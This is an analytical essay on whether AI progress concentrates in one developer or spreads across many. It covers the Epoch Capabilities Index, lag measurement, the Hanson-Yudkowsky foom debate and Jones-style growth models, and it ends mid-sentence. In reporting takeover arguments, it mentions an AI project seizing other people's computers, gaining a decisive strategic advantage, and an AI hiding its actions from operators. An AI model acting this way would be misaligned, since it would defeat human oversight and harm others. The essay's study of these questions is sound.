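# Measuring whether AI progress is concentrated in one actor or spread across many

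## What it means for progress to be concentrated

Researchers and forecasters usually chart AI progress as a single rising line. The line may track the best score any AI system has reached on a test, a total such as the computing power used across the field, or the average of each year's new systems. People extend these lines to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and economists build growth theories around them. But the line can look the same whether one company made all the gains while its competitors made no progress or many companies advanced together. A government that wants to slow the most advanced work would want to know whether it has to deal with one developer or ten.

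An *actor* is a company, a state programme or a bloc of countries that develops AI and whose progress an analyst follows separately. The *frontier* is the highest capability that any actor has reached at a given date. An *aggregate model* of the field follows one total, average or best value and has no separate actors in it, while an *actor-level model* gives each actor its own capability, resources and rate of progress. (The word "model" also means an AI system such as GPT-5. The context nearly always settles which.)

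### Two histories with the same frontier

Suppose four firms, A to D, all start at 145 on some scale of capability, and the best score rises to 150, 155, 160 and then 165 over the next four quarters. In one scenario, A sets all four records and the others stay at 145. In the other, each firm sets one record and stays at that score.

| Quarter | Frontier | One leader (A, B, C, D) | Taking turns (A, B, C, D) |
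|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150, 145, 145, 145 | 150, 145, 145, 145 |
| 2 | 155 | 155, 145, 145, 145 | 150, 155, 145, 145 |
| 3 | 160 | 160, 145, 145, 145 | 150, 155, 160, 145 |
| 4 | 165 | 165, 145, 145, 145 | 150, 155, 160, 165 |

The frontier column is the same in both histories, but the final lead over second place is 20 points with a single leader and 5 points with turn-taking. The frontier climbs 5 points a quarter, so a 20-point lead is a year of frontier progress and a 5-point lead is three months. Even the last-placed firm in the turn-taking history, A at 150, is only nine months behind the frontier. In the first quarter, each firm's score is the same in both histories, so an observer could not have told from the four firms' scores, however much data they had, which history was under way.

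An average is somewhat more informative than the frontier, since the four firms average 150 at the end of the one-leader history and 157.5 at the end of the turn-taking one. But the average is also 157.5 when one firm scores 165 and the other three score 155, which is a lead of 10 points, or six months. Totals have the same weakness. Total spending, for example, can double because every firm spends twice as much or because one firm spends a great deal more. To measure how far ahead the leader is, an analyst needs at least the second-highest score as well.

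The *gap* between two actors is the difference in their scores, in points, on one date, which is the vertical distance between their lines on a chart. The *lag* is the horizontal distance, or the time since the frontier was at the trailing actor's current score. The lag for a given gap depends on how fast the frontier moves. The example uses 20 points a year to keep the arithmetic easy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the frontier on the real index described below has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 20-point gap would be a lag of about 17 months, and a 5-point gap a little over four months.

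A lag can be calculated in several valid ways that give different answers, so a figure is hard to use unless its method is stated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, divided the gap between models by the frontier's rate of progress. The ten best AI models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, and the frontier was rising 0.55 units a year, so the spread was between four and five months. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the overall frontier. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The average lag for January to May 2026 was four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the model it was matched with, the same data gave six months. Dividing Epoch's average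 gap of 8 points by progress of 14 points a year would give nearly seven months.

### What a point of capability is

The scores in the example resemble those of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI combines them because any one test soon becomes useless for comparing models. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near full marks on an easy one.

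Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, assume that the score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, C_m is the capability of the AI model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores, and so place on one scale two models that never sat the same test.

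The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete half the time. On that rough conversion, the leader can handle tasks sixteen times as long as its rivals can in the one-leader history, and twice as long in the turn-taking history.

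Scoring each AI model with one number is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their single score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A firm can therefore be first in one skill and third in another. The index also covers only models with enough published test results, so it omits *internal models*, which their developers use or test but have not released. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. If firm A in the turn-taking history had an unreleased system that scored 175, its rivals would be much further behind than the table shows.

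### Four questions in one word

Someone who calls AI "concentrated" and someone who calls it decentralised can both be right, because they may mean different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a spectrum from "concentrated takeoff", in which AI advances very quickly inside one organisation in one country, to "distributed takeoff" across many. In a forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Barnett (2024) replied that these terms were too vague and distinguished between the development of the best AI models, the provision of AI services to customers, and control over what the systems do. At the time, he thought that development was becoming concentrated, that services were consolidating to a lesser degree, and that control remained spread over a great many users.

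Barnett would measure the concentration of development by the leading firms' shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Different firms may lead on each of these, so it helps to divide development further. Measuring progress then involves four questions: who holds the highest level of capability, who causes the gains, who owns the inputs, and who controls or uses the results.

The developer with the highest-scoring model may own very little of the computing capacity it uses, so chip ownership doesn't reliably show which developer leads. OpenAI was in this position in late 2025. Its GPT-5.2 Pro, released that December, scored 154.2 in Epoch AI's published table, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, though the gap was well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI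 computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on such companies for access to computing capacity, and estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of the year.

Ownership is a loose guide to how much computing power a developer can use. Google held around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI points out that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has to share that stock with Google's other businesses and with outside customers who rent it. Another company may also run a developer's AI models on machines that the developer cannot redirect to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. To explain one developer's progress, an analyst needs to know how much computing power that developer could put into research and training.

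Control and use of AI can also be distributed differently from its development. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partner organisations were already using the model to find and fix bugs before any public release. One firm had built the system, and a chosen group benefited from it while everyone else had to wait. With an open-weight release, by contrast, a single developer may have done all the work, but anybody with suitable hardware can run the model. Access also affects future progress through what modellers call *feedback*, the effect of an actor's present AI capability on the speed of its further progress. If only A's engineers can use A's best system to help build the next one, the benefit stays with A, but if A sells access, B's engineers get some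 of it too.

All four answers depend on who counts as an actor. Epoch AI found that every AI model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the top position changed hands 17 times among individual AI models over much of the same period, though that count includes firms replacing their own models. The record has one leader throughout if the actors are countries, but looks more like turn-taking if they are firms. In the invented example, if A, B, C and D are all in one country and every other country stays at 145, the firms take turns leading while their country leads throughout.

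### Where a gain comes from

Who causes the gains is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because the developer that holds a record may not have caused the gains behind it. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

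Better methods let a developer get more out of each operation. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that gain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) divides the gain into three parts. *Shared algorithmic progress* is improvement that lets all developers do more with the same compute. The paper's example is the transformer, a network design used across the field. *Developer-specific efficiency*, the "secret sauce" of the title, is a lasting advantage of one developer over others at equal compute and date, perhaps from better data or engineering. The third part is whatever is specific to a single AI model, which is kept separate because one unusually successful training run doesn't prove a lasting advantage.

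Suppose a firm trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. Shared improvements have tripled what each operation achieves since a base year, and the firm's private methods double it again, so its effective compute is 10²⁶ × 3 × 2 = 6 × 10²⁶. A rival with the same training compute but only the shared methods has 3 × 10²⁶. The rival could match the firm by using twice as many operations or by learning the private methods.

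In the one-leader history, A's score might have risen from 150 to 165 because A bought more chips each quarter or because it made discoveries that it kept to itself. A rival with enough money can buy more chips too, but it may be unable to match the discoveries. The scores of B, C and D stayed flat, so either shared methods improved little or these firms released no new AI models, since new models trained with much better methods should have scored higher.

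The turn-taking history is also ambiguous. It may reflect *diffusion*, the passage of methods or capabilities from one actor to another. For example, B studies what A did and adds 5 points, and C then learns from B. Or it may reflect a *common cause*, something that moves all actors at once without any of them learning from another. If chips get cheaper every quarter and the firms happen to release their AI models in rotation, the table looks the same. It would also look the same if four firms made separate private discoveries of about equal value.

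### Explanations that fit the same data

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same data, so an analyst cannot use those data to choose between them. The one-leader and turn-taking histories are observationally equivalent to an analyst who has only the frontier, but each firm's scores distinguish them. Even with every score, an analyst cannot tell whether diffusion or a common cause explains the turn-taking history. That would require other data, such as the date each firm adopted a method or the compute used for each AI model.

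The capability index has a milder version of the problem. In the formula above, the predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double all the slopes while halving all the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues choose among these equivalent versions by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. This convention loses no information, because the versions differ only in where zero lies and how big a unit is. We can't use a convention to decide whether one firm or four made the gains, because those are different events.

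The distinction is older than today's AI companies. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed theories of a "singularity", a term for radical and accelerating technological change, and found nine meanings of the word. Under any of them, he added, the change might be local, a "capability takeoff of an entity or small group", or global, a broad evolution of the whole economy. But most of the mathematical models he reviewed track quantities such as knowledge, population or output for a whole society. One critic he mentions, Hamacher, objected that one such model was too coarse and ignored competition and resource allocation.

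Sandberg also wrote that long series of population or economic output data presuppose a large-scale process already under way, and that they can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop. An explosion that began inside one project would be local in his sense, so centuries of world population figures would show no trace of it beforehand.

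## The arguments for one runaway leader and for shared growth

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an intelligence explosion would be local in Sandberg's sense. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it outgrew everyone else, which both men called "foom". Hanson expected many firms to advance together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material.

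Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that picks a set of tools that help improve one another and spends millions on rapid rounds of improvement. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main advances to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become such a set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to build better ones, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

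Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best firm outperforms the second best. The lead should be larger if firms start with unequal resources, if past wins help a firm win again (cumulative advantage), or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It should be smaller if firms buy inputs from each other, learn about each other's work or share technical standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

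### How one project could pull away

The single-leader argument starts with an AI system that can do AI research. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers, who still had to do the inventing themselves. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson (2024) guessed that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He argued that software might improve much faster once AI could fully automate AI research.

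The gains then have to compound. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question of returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. The answer may change abruptly at a threshold. In a written conversation (2021) with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who represented the gradual view, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Two reactors with almost identical designs can produce very different results. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 7 after 5,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, they grow to about 148,000.

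Returns may not stay high for long. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites evidence that good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and the industry compensated with much more labour and capital. The chip record is less damaging to Yudkowsky's argument than the drug record, because an AI project might add researchers by running more copies of its system, though it would still need the hardware to run them.

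Compounding produces a single leader only if the leader keeps the benefit to itself, since every firm's AI could speed up that firm's research. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent might come to control everything, contrasts AI as a technology that developers sell to anyone with AI as an asset specific to one project. In the latter case, the leading project could at some point stop maximising its income and put all of its AI's work into self-improvement. It might also seize other people's computers. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that several firms can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs.

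Fast progress may protect a leader even if it can't keep its methods secret. Suppose rivals need six months to copy whatever the leader does. If research output doubles every year, their output is always about 70% of the leader's. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lag leaves them with less than 2%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has what he called a "decisive strategic advantage" when it is far enough ahead to take complete control of the world. He expected the delay between one project and the next to resemble the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons. A takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might well be over before the second project arrived. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thought a takeoff would very likely last between minutes and a few years. In one of Bostrom's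 models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. The lags that Epoch AI has measured between released AI models are months long, much shorter than those in Bostrom's nuclear comparison. A rival months behind could start its own takeoff before the leader's ended if takeoffs lasted several years, but not if they lasted a week.

Hanson's main objection was that a local intelligence explosion requires a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources to become better at innovation or theft than everyone else put together, when everyone else has AIs too. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. If better software helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the team, the team gains little on them. A team that isolates itself also gives up the revenue it could earn by selling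 its improvements. This objection has less force against a company that already controls a large share of the field's computing power, because that company needs a much smaller research advantage to stay ahead.

### How growth could stay shared

Hanson's positive case, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, was that a sudden local foom is unlikely because innovation is rarely that "lumpy", meaning dependent on a few very large advances. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson gave fifteen arguments against a local explosion, several about lumpiness. He claimed that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had mattered only modestly for performance, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He compared brains to cities and economies, where a lot of capable detail matters more than the overall plan. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited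 didn't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Hanson's claim about design looks weaker now than it did in 2016, because the transformer made a large difference soon afterwards. But the whole field adopted the transformer, which shows that a large advance can still end up shared. Hanson could therefore be right about how gains spread even if he was wrong about the size of innovations.

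Trade and imitation are the next part of the argument. *Paths to singleton* sets out how they might keep projects level even if each tried to guard its methods:

- A project may earn most by renting out its AI. Rivals with money can then use the strongest system in existence to help build their own.
- If information leaks, followers can do "catch-up" research on things that they know to work, which may be quicker than searching for something new.
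- Beyond some point, further research may cost a project more than it earns. The leader then has little reason to push on, while those behind still profit from catching up.

All of these depend on the leader continuing to behave like an ordinary business. A company that expected to win everything might stop renting out its best system, however profitable the rentals were.

Christiano made a different argument in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He wrote that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. He reasoned that if a developer could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform it. So by the time the strongest system arrives, weaker ones have been speeding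 up the economy and AI research for a while, and its owner faces well-equipped rivals.

Yudkowsky argued that a slightly worse design does not necessarily have only a slightly smaller effect. He noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. An AI that is slightly worse at hiding its actions from its operators might not take those actions at all, because it would expect to be caught. Regulation could also keep intermediate systems from changing the economy much, however capable they were.

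The same dispute returned in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier called an intelligence explosion essential to the book's case. She withdrew that wording in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, but still thought the story required a radical break between earlier systems and the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-like abilities.

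Both sides of this exchange mostly argue about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps, but gradual progress can still be concentrated in one company. If a single developer builds both the slightly worse system and the better one, and lets nobody else use either, its lead grows even though its progress is gradual. Christiano's argument supports shared growth only if other firms also have the weaker systems or can rent them.

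### What the historical analogies are worth

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection can't have added many genes in the time available, yet humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft and chimpanzees don't. He infers that small changes in the design of a mind can greatly increase its general ability. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select for usefulness, whereas AI developers do. He therefore expects them to find the useful intermediate steps that evolution skipped. Hanson thought humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture.

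The jump from chimpanzees to humans is hard to dispute, but it is poor evidence about rival companies, which can hire each other's engineers or rent each other's models. Chimpanzees had no similar way to acquire human abilities. And if Hanson is right about culture, humans succeeded as many individuals who constantly copied each other, which looks more like a field of firms than one secretive project.

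Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether farming and industry were large enough changes to be relevant. Hanson argued that success varied much less between competitors in these changes than it had when one form of life eliminated every other form on Earth. He credited this mostly to information leaking more easily. Yet he also wrote that farmers displaced hunters and that industry displaced farming. People who farmed gained at the expense of people who did not, even though no single farm took over the world. Whether the gains count as concentrated therefore depends on which actor is measured, as it does for today's companies and countries.

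Hanson also used past changes in the speed of economic growth to estimate that the next transition would take roughly a decade. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that he doesn't explain why the trend should continue. The objection seems fair, since there have been so few transitions. Past transitions may also be a poor guide because human farmers and manufacturers could not copy themselves in an afternoon, as an AI might.

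Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers' aircraft, the first nuclear reactor and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Earlier gliders didn't fly 80% as well as the Wrights' aircraft, and an almost critical reactor produces little power. These are good examples of small technical steps with sudden results, but they don't establish that the inventor stays ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the writer J. Storrs Hall recalled that money and talent poured into aviation once people accepted that the Wrights' machine worked. This was strong feedback, but it operated across a whole industry.

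### Speed and concentration

People often use "slow takeoff" to mean shared growth and "fast takeoff" to mean a single winner, which confuses the dispute. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* distinguishes between a takeoff's length, smoothness and predictability. Who makes the gains is a separate question from all three.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Richard Ngo wrote in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that this is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

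*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a forecast in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. If ten developers all made that transition within a few months of one another, growth would be extremely fast but shared, and no developer would have a runaway lead.

Slow concentrated growth could come from recruitment. *Paths to singleton* suggests that the best researchers may want to join the most advanced project, which gives it a durable lead well before any takeoff. Suppose the leader gains 16 points a year on a capability index while its nearest rival gains 14. Nobody would notice an explosion, but after ten years the rival would be 20 points, or 15 months, behind.

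### What each side should expect to see

| Observation | One project pulls away | Growth stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and second | Widens, perhaps suddenly | Stays small compared with a year of progress |
| Lag | Rivals take longer and longer to reach the leader's old levels | Rivals catch up in about the same time as before, or sooner |
| Trade between firms | The leader keeps its best systems and methods for its own research | Firms sell access to their best systems, and rivals use them in research |
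| Source of gains | A few large advances that stay private | Many small advances, or large ones that spread |
| More research done by AI | The leader's advantage grows | All the firms speed up together |

A growing gap does not by itself rule out shared growth, because a constant time lag becomes a wider gap when the frontier speeds up. According to Hanson's list, when there are more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. A narrow gap at the top might therefore result from having many competitors, even if none of them copy each other.

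A change of leader fits shared growth best, but it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 commentary, reports near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI in the areas that mattered, though it judges the contest too close to call. In his conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay on trend until an AI project abruptly ended the world, and he expected research prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale. Both men would predict close competition between released products in the years before any such event.

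Trade helps show whether growth is shared only if we know what the leader is selling. A firm that rents out last year's system but uses this year's for its own research would look open to its customers while its advantage compounded out of their sight.

The most useful thing to watch is whether firms' leads lengthen as AI does more of their research, because this bears directly on Yudkowsky's recursivity. An analyst would need to know how much of each firm's research AI does, and when each firm first had a given capability internally. If leads lengthen as AI's share of research rises, and the firms' computing budgets don't explain it, the single-leader argument gains support well before any intelligence explosion. If leads don't lengthen, Yudkowsky can still argue that no firm has reached the necessary threshold, but it becomes harder to defend the claim that a leader's advantage builds on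 itself gradually.

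## Aggregate growth models and what they cannot tell apart

Economists modeled technology that speeds up its own development long before forecasters adapted those models to AI. Analysts can use the models to calculate how strong this feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. But most of the models pool everyone's research into one total, so they don't show whether any actor's lead is growing.

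### The idea-production equation

Many growth theories of the early 1990s predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this "scale effect" and proposed a modified theory. At its core is an equation for how quickly new ideas appear, which writers on AI often put in this form:

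Ȧ = θ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it rises per year. In AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
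- L is the amount of research labour, and λ measures how much more a larger workforce discovers in the same year. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. One reason is duplication, as when several firms race for the same patent.
- A^(1−β) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Old ideas can be tools for finding new ones, but the easy discoveries also come first. The larger β is, the harder further progress gets.
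- θ is a productivity constant, which absorbs everything else that affects the speed of research.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θL^λ / A^β. When β is above zero, growth slows as A rises unless research effort L keeps rising too. Growth stays steady when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, research effort must grow 6% a year to keep technology growing at 3%. Jones therefore concluded that the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth. A larger θ raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

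With a constant workforce, technology grows exponentially at a steady rate if β is zero, and faster and faster if β is negative. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors are far from that condition, so an acceleration in AI would need additional feedback.

### Explosions in a single total

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found such a feedback in human history. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. In the version that Sandberg reviews, technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

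A′ = B L A

where L is now the whole population and B is a constant. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so any improvement in technology soon turns into extra people. Combining the two relations gives

L′ = k L²

where k is another constant. The growth *rate* of the population, L′/L, is then proportional to its size. Suppose it starts at 1% a year. After 50 years the population has doubled and is growing at 2%, after 75 years it has quadrupled and is growing at 4%, and after 100 years the formula gives an infinite population. Various researchers thought that real population figures fitted a curve of this shape well, but the fit has failed since 1970.

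The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a similar model for AI in 1985. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability at research. C is the "effective computer science community", which counts a fixed number of humans plus all the machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys:

C′ = R x

(log x)′ = A C

In the first equation, a yearly AI budget R adds machine researchers in proportion to computing power per dollar. In the second, A is a constant, and a larger community makes computing power per dollar grow faster. In Solomonoff's feedback loop, researchers therefore make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers add more researchers. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and the first year's budget buys as many machine researchers as there are humans, C becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years,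 and with a hundredth about 21. The result is the same whether one laboratory owns all the machines or a thousand do, because C is a total that includes every machine.

Sandberg thought the most solid finding across all these models was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He didn't rule out a model for producing infinite values, since they may only mark where some other factor takes over. But he warned that long-run data probably can't support or dispute an intelligence explosion. That warning applies however well Kremer's curve fits, because Kremer's data don't measure the returns to one AI project's research.

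Hamacher complained that a related family of models, by Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, leaves out competition and coordination problems. In these models, a single stock of "world knowledge" speeds up computers, and computers add to the knowledge. The complaint also applies to Kremer's and Solomonoff's equations. Hamacher's alternative was a "cobweb" model of a market, in which the quantity on sale sets the next price and that price sets the next quantity. This model can settle down, cycle or become chaotic, so it captures some of the instability of a real market. But it has only one price and one quantity, so an analyst could not use it to tell a monopolist from many small sellers.

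Sandberg defended simple models as a starting point. He noted that nobody criticises population models for leaving out individual births, and that more detail can be added later. This defence works when the omitted detail averages out, but the number of laboratories and what they share with each other may not, as a small calculation shows.

### Four laboratories behind one curve

Suppose a laboratory's yearly progress is θ times the square root of its research effort, so that λ = 0.5. One laboratory with an effort of 100 makes progress of 10θ. If the same effort is split equally among four laboratories that start level, each has an effort of 25 and makes progress of 5θ on its own. How fast the frontier moves then depends on what happens to the results.

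If the laboratories share nothing, the frontier moves at 5θ, half as fast as with one laboratory. If they share everything and no two of them discover the same thing, their results add up to 20θ, twice as fast as with one laboratory. Diminishing returns may instead apply to the field's total effort, perhaps because everyone is searching the same limited pool of ideas. In that case the square root applies to the whole 100, and the frontier moves at 10θ, as it would with one laboratory. *Short Note 2* (2016), a University of Copenhagen teaching note on Jones's model, uses this last form, in which each researcher's productivity falls as the total research workforce grows.

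Partial sharing falls in between. If each of N equal laboratories can use a fraction s of every other laboratory's results, and nobody duplicates anything, the frontier's speed relative to a single laboratory is

N^(−λ) × [1 + s(N − 1)]

With four laboratories and λ = 0.5, this is 0.5 when s is 0 and 2 when s is 1. When s is one third, it is 1, so four laboratories that share a third of their results look the same as one laboratory with all the effort.

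Suppose an analyst knows only that total effort is 100 and that the frontier rises by 10 points a year. Fitting progress = θ × √effort to these totals gives a productivity constant of 1, but that constant combines the real productivity of research with the effect of splitting and sharing it. The same totals fit all three cases below, which imply very different outcomes if the industry changed.

| How the laboratories are related | Real θ | Speed if all four merge | Speed if three close and their effort ends |
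|---|---|---|---|
| They share nothing | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| They share everything, without duplication | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Diminishing returns apply to the total | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The aggregate fit predicts a speed of 10 after a merger and 5 after the closures, which is right only in the last row. A government that used it to predict the effect of closing three laboratories could expect the speed of progress to halve, when it might not fall at all or might fall by three quarters.

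More years of the same data would not distinguish the three cases. If total effort varies while the industry's structure stays the same, all three predict the same frontier every year. Adding Jones's A term doesn't distinguish them either. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as effort in every case, and the sharing arrangement changes only A's level. With β = 1, laboratories that share everything eventually have four times the efficiency of laboratories that share nothing, but the two lines have the same slope on a logarithmic chart. An analyst would need to know the real θ from another source to use that difference in level as evidence about sharing.

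### When the industry changes shape

The fitted constant is stable only while the number of laboratories, their relative sizes and the degree of sharing stay the same. If any of them changes, the error in the constant also affects estimates of the quantities forecasters care about most, such as λ and the strength of feedback.

Suppose total effort quadruples because 12 new laboratories join four existing ones of the same size. If the laboratories share nothing, the frontier advances at its old speed because no laboratory moves faster than before. An analyst who compares effort with progress would estimate λ as 0 and conclude that extra research is useless. If the laboratories share everything without duplication, progress quadruples and the estimate is 1. The analyst gets the right answer, 0.5, only if diminishing returns apply to the total effort.

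In aggregate data, growing secrecy between laboratories can look the same as ideas getting harder to find. Suppose four laboratories go from sharing all their results to sharing a third, while their total effort quadruples. The extra effort doubles the speed of progress and the secrecy halves it, so four times the effort produces progress at the same speed as before. The two problems would need different remedies, because firms could reverse the secrecy by publishing.

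The opposite mistake is to attribute faster progress to feedback when the only change is more sharing. If four laboratories that shared nothing begin to share a third of their results, the frontier advances twice as fast with no increase in effort. An analyst who knew that engineers had started using AI at about the same time might attribute the speedup to AI.

Concentration has a similar effect when laboratories share nothing, because the frontier then depends on the largest one. Suppose the leader's share of a fixed total effort rises from 25% to 64%. The frontier's speed rises from 0.5 to 0.8 of what a single laboratory with all the effort would achieve, a 60% increase. Aggregate data would show faster progress from the same effort, even though the only change was that researchers and computers had moved to one company.

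### Whose progress recent models describe

The best-known early model of this kind for AI is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023). *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, describes it as covering all the inputs to AI progress, including hardware research and spending on compute, as well as the effects of partial automation. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, the research input rises. A Jones-type equation gives the resulting software efficiency, which the model multiplies by training compute to get the new level of effective compute.

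The whole industry does hardware research and buys chips, while effective compute describes the training of a particular developer's AI system. Combining them in one loop works if that developer can use everyone's software and hardware progress and everyone's research can use its AI. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms have both since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updated inputs move the model's median dates to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Either a field of open rivals or a single secretive developer could have produced this faster progress, so the revision is not evidence for either.

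*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, also includes hardware and software research that improves efficiency, and extra costs for firms that expand too quickly. Epoch AI, which publishes the model, offers "positive externalities in R&D" (research that benefits people other than those who pay for it) as an optional addition. The core model omits this kind of spillover, which produced the fourfold range of speeds in the four-laboratory example.

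METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is compact enough to show where the different actors enter. Its research equation is

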